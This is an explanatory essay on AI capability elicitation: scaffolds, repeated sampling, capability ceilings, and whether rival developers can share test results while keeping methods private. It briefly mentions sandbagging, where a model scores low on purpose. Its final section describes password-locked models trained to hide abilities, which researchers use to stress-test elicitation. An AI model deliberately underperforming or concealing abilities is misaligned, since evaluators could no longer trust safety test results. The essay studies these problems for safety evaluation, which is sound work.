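# Can rival AI developers share elicitation findings but keep elicitation methods private?

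## What is capability elicitation, and why does one model have many scores?

Capability elicitation is the work of drawing out the most an AI model can do on a task after its main training, by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it try many times or training it a little further. Companies that build large language models, government institutes and private testing organisations do this mainly for safety, to find out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer network, or could do serious harm while running on its own. But a technique that brings out a dangerous ability will often bring out useful ones too, and customers pay for those. Competing developers who want to cooperate on safety could therefore share what they find out about particular models but keep their techniques private. Whether they can keep the two separate depends a good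 deal on how testing works, and on the fact that a model has no single score.

The nearest thing to an official definition of elicitation comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes elicitation as unlocking or enhancing the abilities of an already trained model, so that testers can measure them at a level that suits the purpose of the test. The network says this level is not always the upper limit. Someone who wants to know how a customer-service assistant performs on an ordinary day should elicit ordinary performance. Testers assessing danger have reason to aim closer to the limit, because an attacker will not stop at the default settings.

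### Why a plain test understates a model

In a plain test, the tester asks a model a question under default settings and grades its single answer. Models can fail such tests for reasons that have little to do with ability. METR (2024), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, listed reasons it had seen in its work with agents, which are models that take a series of actions instead of giving one reply. A bug in the surrounding software may cut off the task instructions. The model may refuse on ethical grounds or wrongly say it cannot use the internet. It may also submit an answer without checking it, with most of its budget unspent.

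METR calls these failures spurious because a bug fix or a small amount of extra training removes them on nearly any task. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical idea or loses track of information from earlier in a long job. Other failures involve trade-offs. For example, if an agent runs out of budget because it checks each step too carefully, correcting this might hurt its performance elsewhere. METR advises fixing every spurious failure, or even counting the run as a success, and leaving real failures that survive a good-faith effort to fix them. It described this classification as an informed guess that no experiment had yet confirmed. The "real" label is also provisional, because the cause may lie in the model or in supporting software that nobody has yet built well enough.

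### The main techniques

The cheapest technique is prompting, in which the tester rewrites the instructions, for instance to make the model plan ahead or break the task into parts. Testers can also give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, so that it can, for example, run a calculation instead of guessing the result. A scaffold, which benchmark makers often call a harness, is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop where it acts, receives the result and acts again. Testers can also generate many answers and choose the best, or have several instances of the model criticise one another's work. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2025, lists these five techniques and cites research that equates the gains from such techniques with a five- to twentyfold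 increase in training compute. None of the five changes the model itself, but fine-tuning does, because it trains the model further on a narrower set of data or tasks. METR recommends at least a basic round of fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions and uses its tools properly.

Choosing among many attempts has simple arithmetic behind it. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

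1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time. The extra tries help only if someone can pick out the right answer, which is easy for a software exploit that either works or fails but may be very hard for a medical diagnosis. Some benchmarks use a rule called pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. This measures something different from accuracy on a single try, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to state which rule they used.

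In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, depending on the harness it ran in. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, and that run cost less ($19,000 against $26,000). The technology news site TNW highlighted another result in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, set to none. That is 34 points above its score at maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

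Many people, including TNW's reporters, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures came from different harnesses. A few weeks before, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which attributes Sol's low scores largely to the absence of retained reasoning and compaction.

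Academic papers are often no more careful. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the capability. They audited more than 18,000 papers that evaluate language models. Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could check, about one in five disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

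### Scores, gaps and ceilings

For a fixed benchmark and grading rule, S(m, e) is the score of model m under elicitation method e. Astra's two results are S(m, e₁) = 62.7% and S(m, e₂) = 99.9%, with the same m in both.

An elicitation finding is a result about a particular m: that it scored 61%, that it crossed some level of concern, that it cannot get past 30%. An elicitation method is the e, a technique that somebody can take away and apply to another model m′, which gives S(m′, e). Now let E be the set of all methods that are feasible, and let S*(m) be the highest score that any of them would produce:

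S*(m) = max S(m, e), over all e in E.

The elicitation gap of a method e on a model m is S*(m) − S(m, e), the difference between the best score the testers could have got and the score they did get. A capability ceiling is the claim that S*(m) ≤ c for some stated level c.

Since S*(m) is a maximum, S(m, e) ≤ S*(m) for every method, so every test gives a lower bound, provided its score isn't inflated. A score can be too high if the model has memorised the answers or the testers have tuned their prompts on the same questions they report. The international network's remedy is to divide the questions into a handful for exploring, roughly 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remainder, which nobody looks at beforehand, for one final run.

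A ceiling is a much stronger claim than a score because it covers every method in E, including untried ones, and a single new method can refute it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When Google's Project Naptime put the same model into a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. A ceiling of 5% would have been too low by a factor of fourteen, even without repeated attempts.

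Barnett and Thiergart conclude that behavioural tests cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out the model's best performance. They add that a model might score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) uses the term "capability overhang" for the more general condition in which models have abilities that researchers do not know about.

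That conclusion is right about unconditional ceilings, but whether testers can support a ceiling depends largely on what E includes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of leading developers, bases the amount of elicitation on what a relevant attacker could realistically do with the money, skills and alternatives available. Testers can support a claim that no amateur with public tools will get a model past 30%, provided they are better at elicitation than amateurs. Barnett and Thiergart grant that, for misuse, testers need to cover only what humans can elicit. The harder case they raise is a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

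E also widens over time. A model that fails a test with today's tools may pass with tools released next year, so the Forum describes developers who leave a buffer or give their results an expiry date. METR likewise suggested a safety margin for improvements made after the test, whether by the developer's own staff or by outsiders who have stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

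### Two developers and one scaffold

These quantities can differ when two companies are involved. In an invented example, developers A and B each have their own model and scaffold, and both use the same benchmark of dangerous tasks.

| | Plain test | B's scaffold | A's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 22% | not tried | 61% |
| B's model | 25% | 40% | 58% (B does not know this) |

Suppose A tells B only that its model scored 61%. B learns that a rival model can do well over half of these tasks, which may be a reason to worry about the field as a whole and to look again at B's own 40%. But B cannot tell whether A has a better model or a better elicitation method. If A adds its plain score of 22%, B can see that the two models perform about equally without help, so the difference probably lies in the scaffolds, and B's own elicitation has probably fallen short. B still does not know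 how far short, or what to do about it. A's 61% puts no bound on what B's model can score, and AISI warns that elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model to another. For all B knows, A's scaffold would have lifted B's model to 45%, or not at all.

If B had the scaffold itself, it would find that its model scores 58% rather than 40%, so the elicitation gap under B's own method was at least 18 points. The gap could be larger because 58%, too, is only a lower bound. B could also use the scaffold on its next model and, if the tasks resemble ordinary work, in its products.

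The example also shows that we can learn little about the models by comparing headline scores. B leads by 3 points on the plain test. A leads by 21 when each company uses its own scaffold, but by only 3 when both models use A's. So 18 of the 21 points come from the difference in scaffolds, and A would lose that part of its lead by sharing its method.

### Why safety thresholds depend on elicitation

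These distinctions matter in practice because developers have tied promises to test results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the design they share. A developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, then tests its models for them. One example is giving people with basic technical training significant help in making a chemical or biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards. In some frameworks, the developer first does a second assessment of the remaining risk.

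METR set out the procedure for such a decision in its example protocol of 2024. The developer elicits the model's abilities on practice tasks, runs it on the real ones and combines the results into a score. It then raises the score to allow for further elicitation or scaling and compares it with the threshold. Weak elicitation introduces an error that carries through every later step. If the threshold in the example above were 50%, B would report in good faith, but wrongly, that its model, with a score of 40%, needs no extra safeguards. More runs of the same test would not correct this. METR advises testers to repeat runs until the whole confidence interval lies below the threshold, but repetition only narrows the uncertainty around S(m, e). B's interval would narrow around 40%, while S*(m) would still be 58% or above.

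Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, gave this dependence as a reason to fund better science. In an early 2025 call for proposals, it worried that evaluations were not mature enough to support the commitments that rely on them. It asked for reliable upper bounds on what AI agents can do "within available budgets", a limit that plays the same role as E.

So rivals have some reason to share what they learn. A model that B wrongly believes is harmless is a danger to people who have never dealt with B, and a public disaster would probably hurt A's business too. Separate teams also repeat one another's failed experiments. AISI has called for shared elicitation practices across the field, partly because inconsistent methods make it hard to apply lessons from one setting to another.

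METR considers elicitation adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score. It wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to do so, and ideally a second team would later try to prove them wrong. In the example, A's engineers could disprove such a declaration about B's 40% score almost at once, but either they would have to hand over their scaffold or B would have to let them run its model.

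## What is the findings-only rule, and who has argued for or against it?

Under the findings-only rule, rival developers freely share what they learn about particular models but keep their elicitation methods private. They treat those methods as capability work, meaning research that makes AI systems more able in general and that companies have commercial reasons not to share. In the notation above, a developer shares the model m and the score S(m, e) but not e. In the invented example, Company A would tell B that its model scored 61% with a scaffold and 22% without, or that the model had crossed a threshold, but it would not share the scaffold.

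Nobody seems to have published a defence of the whole rule, and its two halves come from different people with different worries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a detailed case for sharing findings, but he would have shared some methods as well. Several later papers warn that elicitation methods are sensitive, mostly because malicious users or rival states might apply them, and some of the same writers are wary of sharing findings too.

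### An early sketch

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), Christiano and twenty co-authors list four kinds of hazardous information that testing for dangerous capabilities can produce: the results, the test datasets, the elicitation techniques, and any models deliberately trained to be dangerous. They urge particular caution over techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop, because a bad actor could use them on similar models. They also worry about sharing results, because news that a weapon is possible may be enough to start somebody building it. They repeat the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

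They also worry about competition. A rival that sees strong scores on an unreleased model can infer that a better product is coming, and may rush out its own or cut back on safety to catch up. They therefore sketch, purely as an illustration, a policy under which a developer would promptly report unexpected or important signs that a model is inclined to do harm. The report would include only a high-level account of how the developer trained the model, or more if a class of training methods is causing the problem. The developer would also report when a model passed certain capability thresholds, which developers could set high to avoid giving away detail. Anything further would wait until deployment. If the threshold were 50%, A would tell B that its model had crossed it, but B would not learn about the 61% or the 22% until A released the model. This is much stricter than the findings-only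 rule, since it holds back most findings as well as the methods.

### Christiano's argument for sharing more

Two months later, Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argued for much more openness. At the time he directed the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. The team had asked him to share his views publicly, but he spoke only for himself.

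He wanted evaluators to share their tasks and testing frameworks, the results for particular agents, and discussions of what those agents do well and badly. He also wanted them to share information about agent design that may improve slightly on the state of the art, insofar as it is "hard to decouple" from the results. This goes beyond the findings-only rule, because he would rather publish a small improvement in agent design than withhold the result attached to it.

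He thought most of the benefit comes from people no longer underestimating AI. A developer who underestimates its model will spend too little on guarding it, because how much security a model needs depends largely on what a thief could do with it. Even a cautious developer may wrongly assume, for example, that a model cannot tell a test from the real world. He also thought governments respond to the dangerous abilities they know about, and that clear public evidence makes a reckless policy harder to defend. He believed a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

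He accepted that the same information would speed up AI development by attracting investment and helping researchers see where to work. But he guessed that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the costs, and he called this a "wild guess". He had several reasons for thinking the costs were small:

- The people most eager to scale up AI were already running into diminishing returns, so more enthusiasm would add little. The policies of governments and companies seemed to him more sensitive to clear evidence.
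- Researchers who work with language models every day already have a good feel for them, so published findings mostly inform everybody else.
- Recent progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, and had not depended much on a detailed picture of what models can and cannot do.
- Money that arrives earlier makes it harder to keep scaling up later.
- Many techniques would turn up anyway. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

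Christiano's ratio covers all the information on his list. He did not estimate findings and methods separately, so the ratio doesn't help us decide where to draw a line between them. A defender of the findings-only rule would say that sharing only findings keeps most of the benefit and avoids most of the harm. Christiano doesn't argue this, and his point about chain of thought counts against it. If rivals will rediscover a method within a couple of months, hiding it prevents little harm.

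He had another argument that applied only to agents, by which he meant systems that break a job into steps a person can read and check. He argued that good agents let a developer reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model and see more of what the system is doing. Companies were spending billions on bigger models, and he feared that if they spent only millions on agents, a small investment later could cause a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. He called this an overhang.

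He put rough numbers on the overhang. He guessed that if work on agents speeds up AI by one day now, it gives back half a day later, because someone will already have made the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, when far more people will be working on the risks. The trade is worthwhile when the fraction of a day given back, multiplied by the relative value of a later day, is greater than 1. His central guesses give 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is break-even. With 0.9 of a day given back the product is 1.8, and with 0.2 it is 0.4, so the trade could be worthwhile or not within the range he allowed. He described himself as ambivalent about the net effect of better agents, but he strongly discouraged anyone from improving them for the sake of safety, since capability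 researchers would be doing that anyway.

### What ARC Evals left out

On 1 August 2023, Christiano added a note to his post because ARC Evals had just published a description of its work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team had left out the transcripts of the runs, the details of the agents it had built around the models, and any detailed discussion of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more of this kind of information, for the reasons in his post. If outsiders gain the most from publication, as he believes, these omissions matter more, because someone who has never worked with an agent will learn more from reading how it fails than from a table of tasks.

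The details of the agents are methods, so the findings-only rule would also keep them private. But ARC Evals also withheld most of the strengths and weaknesses, which are findings, and it blurred the scores. One commenter worried that developers would compete for the best result on ARC's tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task across all the models. The team replied that it had reported how many agents completed each task, which also makes it harder to compare models.

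This fitted the team's general caution. At a conference earlier that year, its speaker had said that the team did not, by default, publish the capabilities or techniques it discovered. The speaker worried that a start-up might hear that a model could scam people and build a product on that ability, and that other people would pick up the team's techniques. The speaker still thought the work was worth doing, as long as the team contributed little to improving models compared with what the companies and the public were already doing.

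### The replies

Most of the argument under Christiano's post was about agents. One commenter, who still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, expected developers to build agents mainly by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on long, complicated tasks. The commenter thought such agents would do more of their planning internally, where nobody can read it. Christiano replied that models did much better when they could reason in words, and he offered to bet that the performance gaps between snap answers, written reasoning and tool use would widen. He also revised the post to clarify that he meant better scaffolding rather than better training of whole agents. Someone later replied that oddities in the written reasoning of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, suggested that readable reasoning might not last.

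If Christiano's distinction holds, the category "elicitation method" may be too broad, because prompts and scaffolds keep the steps readable, whereas heavy fine-tuning may not. One reader drew a rule of thumb from the post that nearly reverses the findings-only rule on methods. Under this rule of thumb, techniques for training the base model are bad to share, while evaluations and their results are good to share. Scaffolding, prompting and later training that draws out more ability are also good to share, provided they don't add opaque reasoning inside the model.

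Another commenter thought the answer depended on what people would have done anyway. In 2023 somebody released ChaosGPT, an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. An evaluator who imitates such an agent in a controlled test adds little danger, because other people were going to build it regardless. An evaluator who builds a much better version, or builds it much sooner, may add a lot. The commenter admitted that testers can't always know beforehand which they are doing. Under this standard, unlike the findings-only rule, a developer would publish a method that everyone is about to discover and might hold back a surprising result.

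One commenter also asked what evaluators should do if one of these analyses led to a large improvement. Christiano's list covers only small improvements, so a large one would need a separate decision. He agreed with another commenter that readers could reject his view of agents and still want evaluation results published, because understanding AI's abilities is valuable enough to justify it. That commenter added that evaluators should be very careful with anything that might leak capability secrets.

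### A survey of safety researchers

In September 2023, Open Philanthropy, the funder that called for better science of evaluation, asked a wider group a related question. One of its staff wanted to invite grant proposals for better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world, and warned that the work would probably bring superhuman AI sooner. The organiser emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years, and 30 replied. The main question was whether running this call for proposals would be positive or negative, ignoring opportunity cost. Twenty-five chose "positive" or "lean positive", one chose "lean negative", and four had no idea. Their first instincts were less settled, with 16 liking the idea at once and 11 feeling torn.

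This is decent evidence that people worried about AI were willing to accept some acceleration in return for better measurement, but it is weaker because the organiser picked the respondents. A critic also pointed out that the organiser had a lot of influence over the field's funding and that the replies were not anonymous. The organiser, who is married to Christiano and disclosed this, made ARC Evals ineligible for the money.

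Nobody asked the respondents whether evaluators should publish their methods, but some of the written answers come closer to that question. One respondent thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million run that trained frontier models on many game environments, but probably good to fund fine-tuning runs under about $1 million. Another was even more confident about tests for dangerous capabilities than about measuring real-world ability, partly because such tests have less to do with advancing AI overall. A third feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and doubted that anyone had a workable plan for handling a model that turned out to be dangerous.

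### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a plan in 2023. According to Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, it has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, pauses the development and deployment of similar models, and publishes no related research.
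3. Other developers learn that someone has discovered a model with dangerous capabilities. They also pause work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, the capabilities are open to analysis, and developers put adequate safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise pauses after a model fails a test. Developers could promise nothing and pause only under public pressure. They could sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to notify each other of failures and to pause. Each developer could instead make its own agreement with the same auditor, who would test all their models and notify the others when one fails. Or the law could require them to pause. Felstead sees a considerable antitrust risk in the contract between developers.

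Under this scheme, as under the findings-only rule, developers share a finding with rivals but don't publish the research behind it. However, they withhold much more than elicitation methods, and they do so for the length of a pause to stop a dangerous ability from spreading. The scheme also shows how little a rival may learn from a bare finding. If B hears that A's model failed, B has to work out which of its own models are similar. It would presumably test them, but with its weaker scaffold it would get 40% and might conclude that it has nothing to pause. An auditor who applied the same methods to both companies' models could prevent this without showing either company the other's scaffold.

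### Sharing methods, or keeping them back

Since 2025 several writers have addressed elicitation methods directly, though usually with governments in mind. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assessed the risks of cooperation between countries such as the United States and China in four areas of research. They thought that cooperation on evaluations was unlikely to advance the world's most capable AI directly, because evaluations mostly measure systems without improving them. They made an exception for elicitation techniques, which they called "particularly sensitive" to share because a rival could use them directly to improve its systems. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved models' performance on many tasks and is now in the system prompts of some reasoning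 models. They also warned that a good quantitative test of a dangerous ability could guide someone trying to build a system with that ability.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) comes closest to the findings-only rule. It describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, rather than just testing them, "could be sensitive to share". This is a brief caution in a list of research priorities, and it doesn't address whether rivals should exchange results. Eliciting is also hard to separate from testing, since every test uses some elicitation method and a weak method gives a low score.

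Thurnherr (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about findings and methods in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, which considers what the British and American government institutes should share with partner institutes in other countries. She would withhold results for an unreleased model by default, because a leak to economic competitors could make the companies whose models are tested lose trust in the institutes. She puts detailed evaluation methods, including ways to elicit dangerous capabilities, in a "gray area" that the institutes should decide case by case. Sharing these methods would let more institutes run evaluations, but a leak could help malicious actors.

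Results that the institutes share after deployment are in the same gray area, so her answer for findings depends largely on timing. The findings-only rule doesn't account for timing. Although a government institute holds other people's secrets and a developer holds its own, developer A has much the same reason to hesitate before telling developer B about a model that A plans to sell next month.

AISI went further and asked for methods to be shared. Its staff record failed experiments as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat them, and its published checklist includes advice on designing prompts and scaffolds. It wants shared practices to extend to the "broader capabilities communities", with common tools and places to exchange practices and results responsibly. These communities include the people a findings-only developer would keep its methods from.

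AISI does not sell a model, so it has no product lead to lose, and the word "responsibly" leaves it room to withhold some things. Its warning that methods often transfer poorly supports both sides of the debate. If developer A's scaffold does little for developer B's model, B gains no commercial advantage from seeing it, but B also learns little about its own model.

### The four assumptions

The findings-only rule makes sense only if elicitation methods also contribute to capability work. A scaffold that raises a model's score on dangerous tasks must also make the model better at things customers pay for, or at least help a developer build stronger systems. "Think step by step" is one such method. Other methods may only correct a faulty measurement, for instance by fixing a bug that cuts off the instructions. Developers who keep those methods secret protect nothing of value and leave their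 rivals with worse safety tests.

Findings also have to be useful without the methods. When A reports 61%, B must be able to respond sensibly, such as by retesting its own model, adding safeguards as a precaution or asking for an outside evaluation.

Findings must also not reveal the methods. The more A explains, the more B can use the result, but the more easily B can reconstruct the scaffold. Transcripts of test runs are the obvious difficulty. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends them as a way for outside evaluators to check a company's results, but warns that they might contain hazardous information. It suggests redacting sensitive material, restricting high-risk reports to evaluators with strong security, or using non-disclosure agreements. Rival developers are a harder case than outside evaluators because their engineers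 would know what to look for and could use it in their own products.

Finally, sharing findings has to carry less legal risk than sharing methods. Competition authorities look closely at what rivals tell one another, and a score for an unreleased model may reveal a good deal about a company's next product. If authorities object more to sharing scores than to sharing prompting techniques, A and B would face less legal risk by sharing the scaffold and keeping the score private.

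## Do elicitation methods make models better, or only measure them better?

One could test the assumption that elicitation methods are also capability work by asking whether each method unlocks an ability the model already has or adds a new one. Testers need that distinction, but it is a poor guide to what a rival would gain from the method.

### Unlocking an ability and adding one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it exhibit the capability, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French words as a professional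 translator would, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary.

This definition covers only prompts, but *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to further training. It defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training. It classes training as elicitation if it makes those behaviours more frequent, and as creation if it brings new behaviours within reach.

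They use a simple model of training to show where the line falls. Suppose a model gives answer y with probability p₀(y) before training. Training rewards the answer by R(y), while a penalty of strength β keeps the trained model close to the original. The ideal result of that training is a new probability

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

A good but rare answer a therefore overtakes a bad but common answer b only if

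R(a) − R(b) > β · ln(p₀(b)/p₀(a)).

If the model gives b half the time and a once in a thousand tries, the logarithm is ln 500, or about 6.2, so the reward gap must exceed 6.2β. Training can achieve that, and the benchmark score may rise sharply even though the model could produce a all along. As p₀(a) approaches zero, the required gap grows without limit, and reweighting the answers the model already gives no longer helps. The new behaviour then has to come from another source, such as better demonstrations, a search procedure or a tool.

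A language model gives almost every sequence of words some small probability, so in practice whether an answer counts as accessible depends on the tester's budget. A tester who can make thousands of attempts can find an answer that appears once in a thousand tries, but one who can make only ten probably can't. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea and don't claim that there is one correct way to measure it.

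They also classify much of the training that teaches models to follow instructions as unlocking, because it mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do. Yet this training helps turn a raw language model into a chatbot that people will pay for. Customers buy the abilities a model exhibits, so a technique that only unlocks existing abilities can be very valuable. A rival gains from a method if it works on the rival's own models, helps with ordinary work and isn't already common knowledge.

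### What elicitation is worth in computing power

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put very different techniques on a single scale. They added a technique to a model trained with compute C and measured its performance. They then estimated C′, the compute needed to train an equally good model without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

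For example, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better on two sets of maths word problems when it wrote out its reasoning than the 540-billion-parameter version did without writing out its reasoning. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much training compute (540/62). Writing out the reasoning therefore improved results on these problems about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute.

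Davidson and colleagues calculated gains for a representative set of techniques, often as lower bounds, from other people's published results rather than their own experiments. Most gains were equivalent to using more than 5 times as much training compute, and some to more than 20 times. One-time training for a technique typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, although some techniques needed far more compute for each answer.

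| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out reasoning step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| An agent scaffold that searches over possible actions | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
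| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science and technology, above 67 on maths | About 10% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Above 3,900 for following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | About 0.31% | 1 |

We can convert these gains into time. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, a gain of G is worth ln G / ln g years of growth. *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts g at about 5 for the largest language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. A fivefold gain is then worth one year (11 to 14 months across the interval) and a twentyfold gain about 1.9 years (20 to 26 months).

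That would give a competitor a large head start, but only on the benchmark where the technique was measured. More training compute tends to help with nearly everything, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. The tool-using model in the table got no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

Davidson and colleagues also warned that researchers tend to pick benchmarks that favor their techniques, and that a huge gain may only mean that extra training wouldn't have helped much on that test. Some of the models in their comparisons were trained on too little text for their size, which inflates the estimated gain. When they recalculated the gain from written reasoning using different models, it was smaller. They often couldn't calculate a gain for agent scaffolds, because no amount of extra training lets a bare language model browse the web or run code.

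Their figures describe models from around 2020 to 2023, so they are mainly historical, although AISI still cited the range of five to twenty in 2025. More recent work usually reports gains in benchmark points. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Pimpale and colleagues for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the model solved 33% of tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. We can't convert these gains into years without knowing how benchmark scores change with training compute.

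### How a prompting trick became part of training

Chain-of-thought prompting is the strongest case for treating elicitation as capability work. In a systematic 2022 study, Wei and colleagues prompted models with a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, so that the models would reason in the same way. This required no further training, and larger models usually gained more from it.

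Researchers then improved the technique. According to Davidson and colleagues, one group added a planning step, another had the model ask itself follow-up questions, and a third fine-tuned a model on reasoning the model had generated. The fine-tuning matters most here because it moved the technique from the prompt into the model.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In its account of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, OpenAI says it now trains its models to think in private messages before they reply or use a tool. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Developers changed many other things over the same period, so we can't attribute the whole difference to chain of thought.

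A technique that began as a way to draw out what a model could already do became part of how companies build their products. A tester in 2020 would have struggled to predict this from the prompt alone. Once the technique is part of training, the prompt presumably adds much less, and a developer would lose nothing by telling a rival about it.

### Repeated sampling depends on who picks the answer

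Generating many answers turns up rare ones, which Li and Liu describe as the tails of a model's accessible support. Davidson and colleagues give an example from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving competitive programming problems. A model with 300 million parameters, given a million attempts per problem, beat one with 9 billion parameters given a thousand attempts, although the larger model had taken about a hundred times as much compute to train.

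To choose which ten programs to submit, the system discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved on further tests, and took one from each of the ten largest groups. A company could use that procedure in a product.

Under the pass@k rule, by contrast, the benchmark's hidden answers determine which attempt counts, and customers don't have those answers. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports the size of this difference for agents that build machine-learning systems. When an agent made several independent attempts and submitted the one that looked best on its own checks, it ranked 6.8 percentile points lower against human competitors than it would have with its actual best attempt.

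A developer who tells a rival "we took the best of 100 attempts" gives away nothing of commercial value, but a trained checker that can find the best attempt without seeing the correct answers is commercially valuable. The checker in the table above allowed a 6-billion-parameter model to beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

A good checker can also improve the model itself, because it can select the model's best answers for training. Greenblatt and colleagues used a procedure called expert iteration, in which the model generates hundreds of answers and the researchers keep the best tenth, fine-tune the model on them and repeat the process.

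### Fine-tuning and models with hidden abilities

It is often hard to tell whether fine-tuning restored an ability or taught a new one. To avoid this problem, Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities by training models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance an elicitation technique recovered without it.

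In their main experiments, they hid four abilities in 7-billion-parameter models: writing code, solving maths problems, finding errors in programs and answering multiple-choice questions. On the first three, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, although for finding errors, a large gap remained even with many demonstrations. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one carries so little information.

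Training on part of a subject usually unlocked the rest of it, and sometimes unlocked abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. Training on worse demonstrations recovered less ability. Models that learned from Llama 7B, a weaker teacher, outperformed it but often fell well short of what they could do with the password.

Rewarding correct answers without showing any demonstrations recovered most of the performance on code and error-finding, but worked much less well on maths. The locked model was imitating a model so bad at maths that it rarely produced a correct solution, so there was little to reward. In a separate toy experiment, tiny models that had hidden their abilities from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

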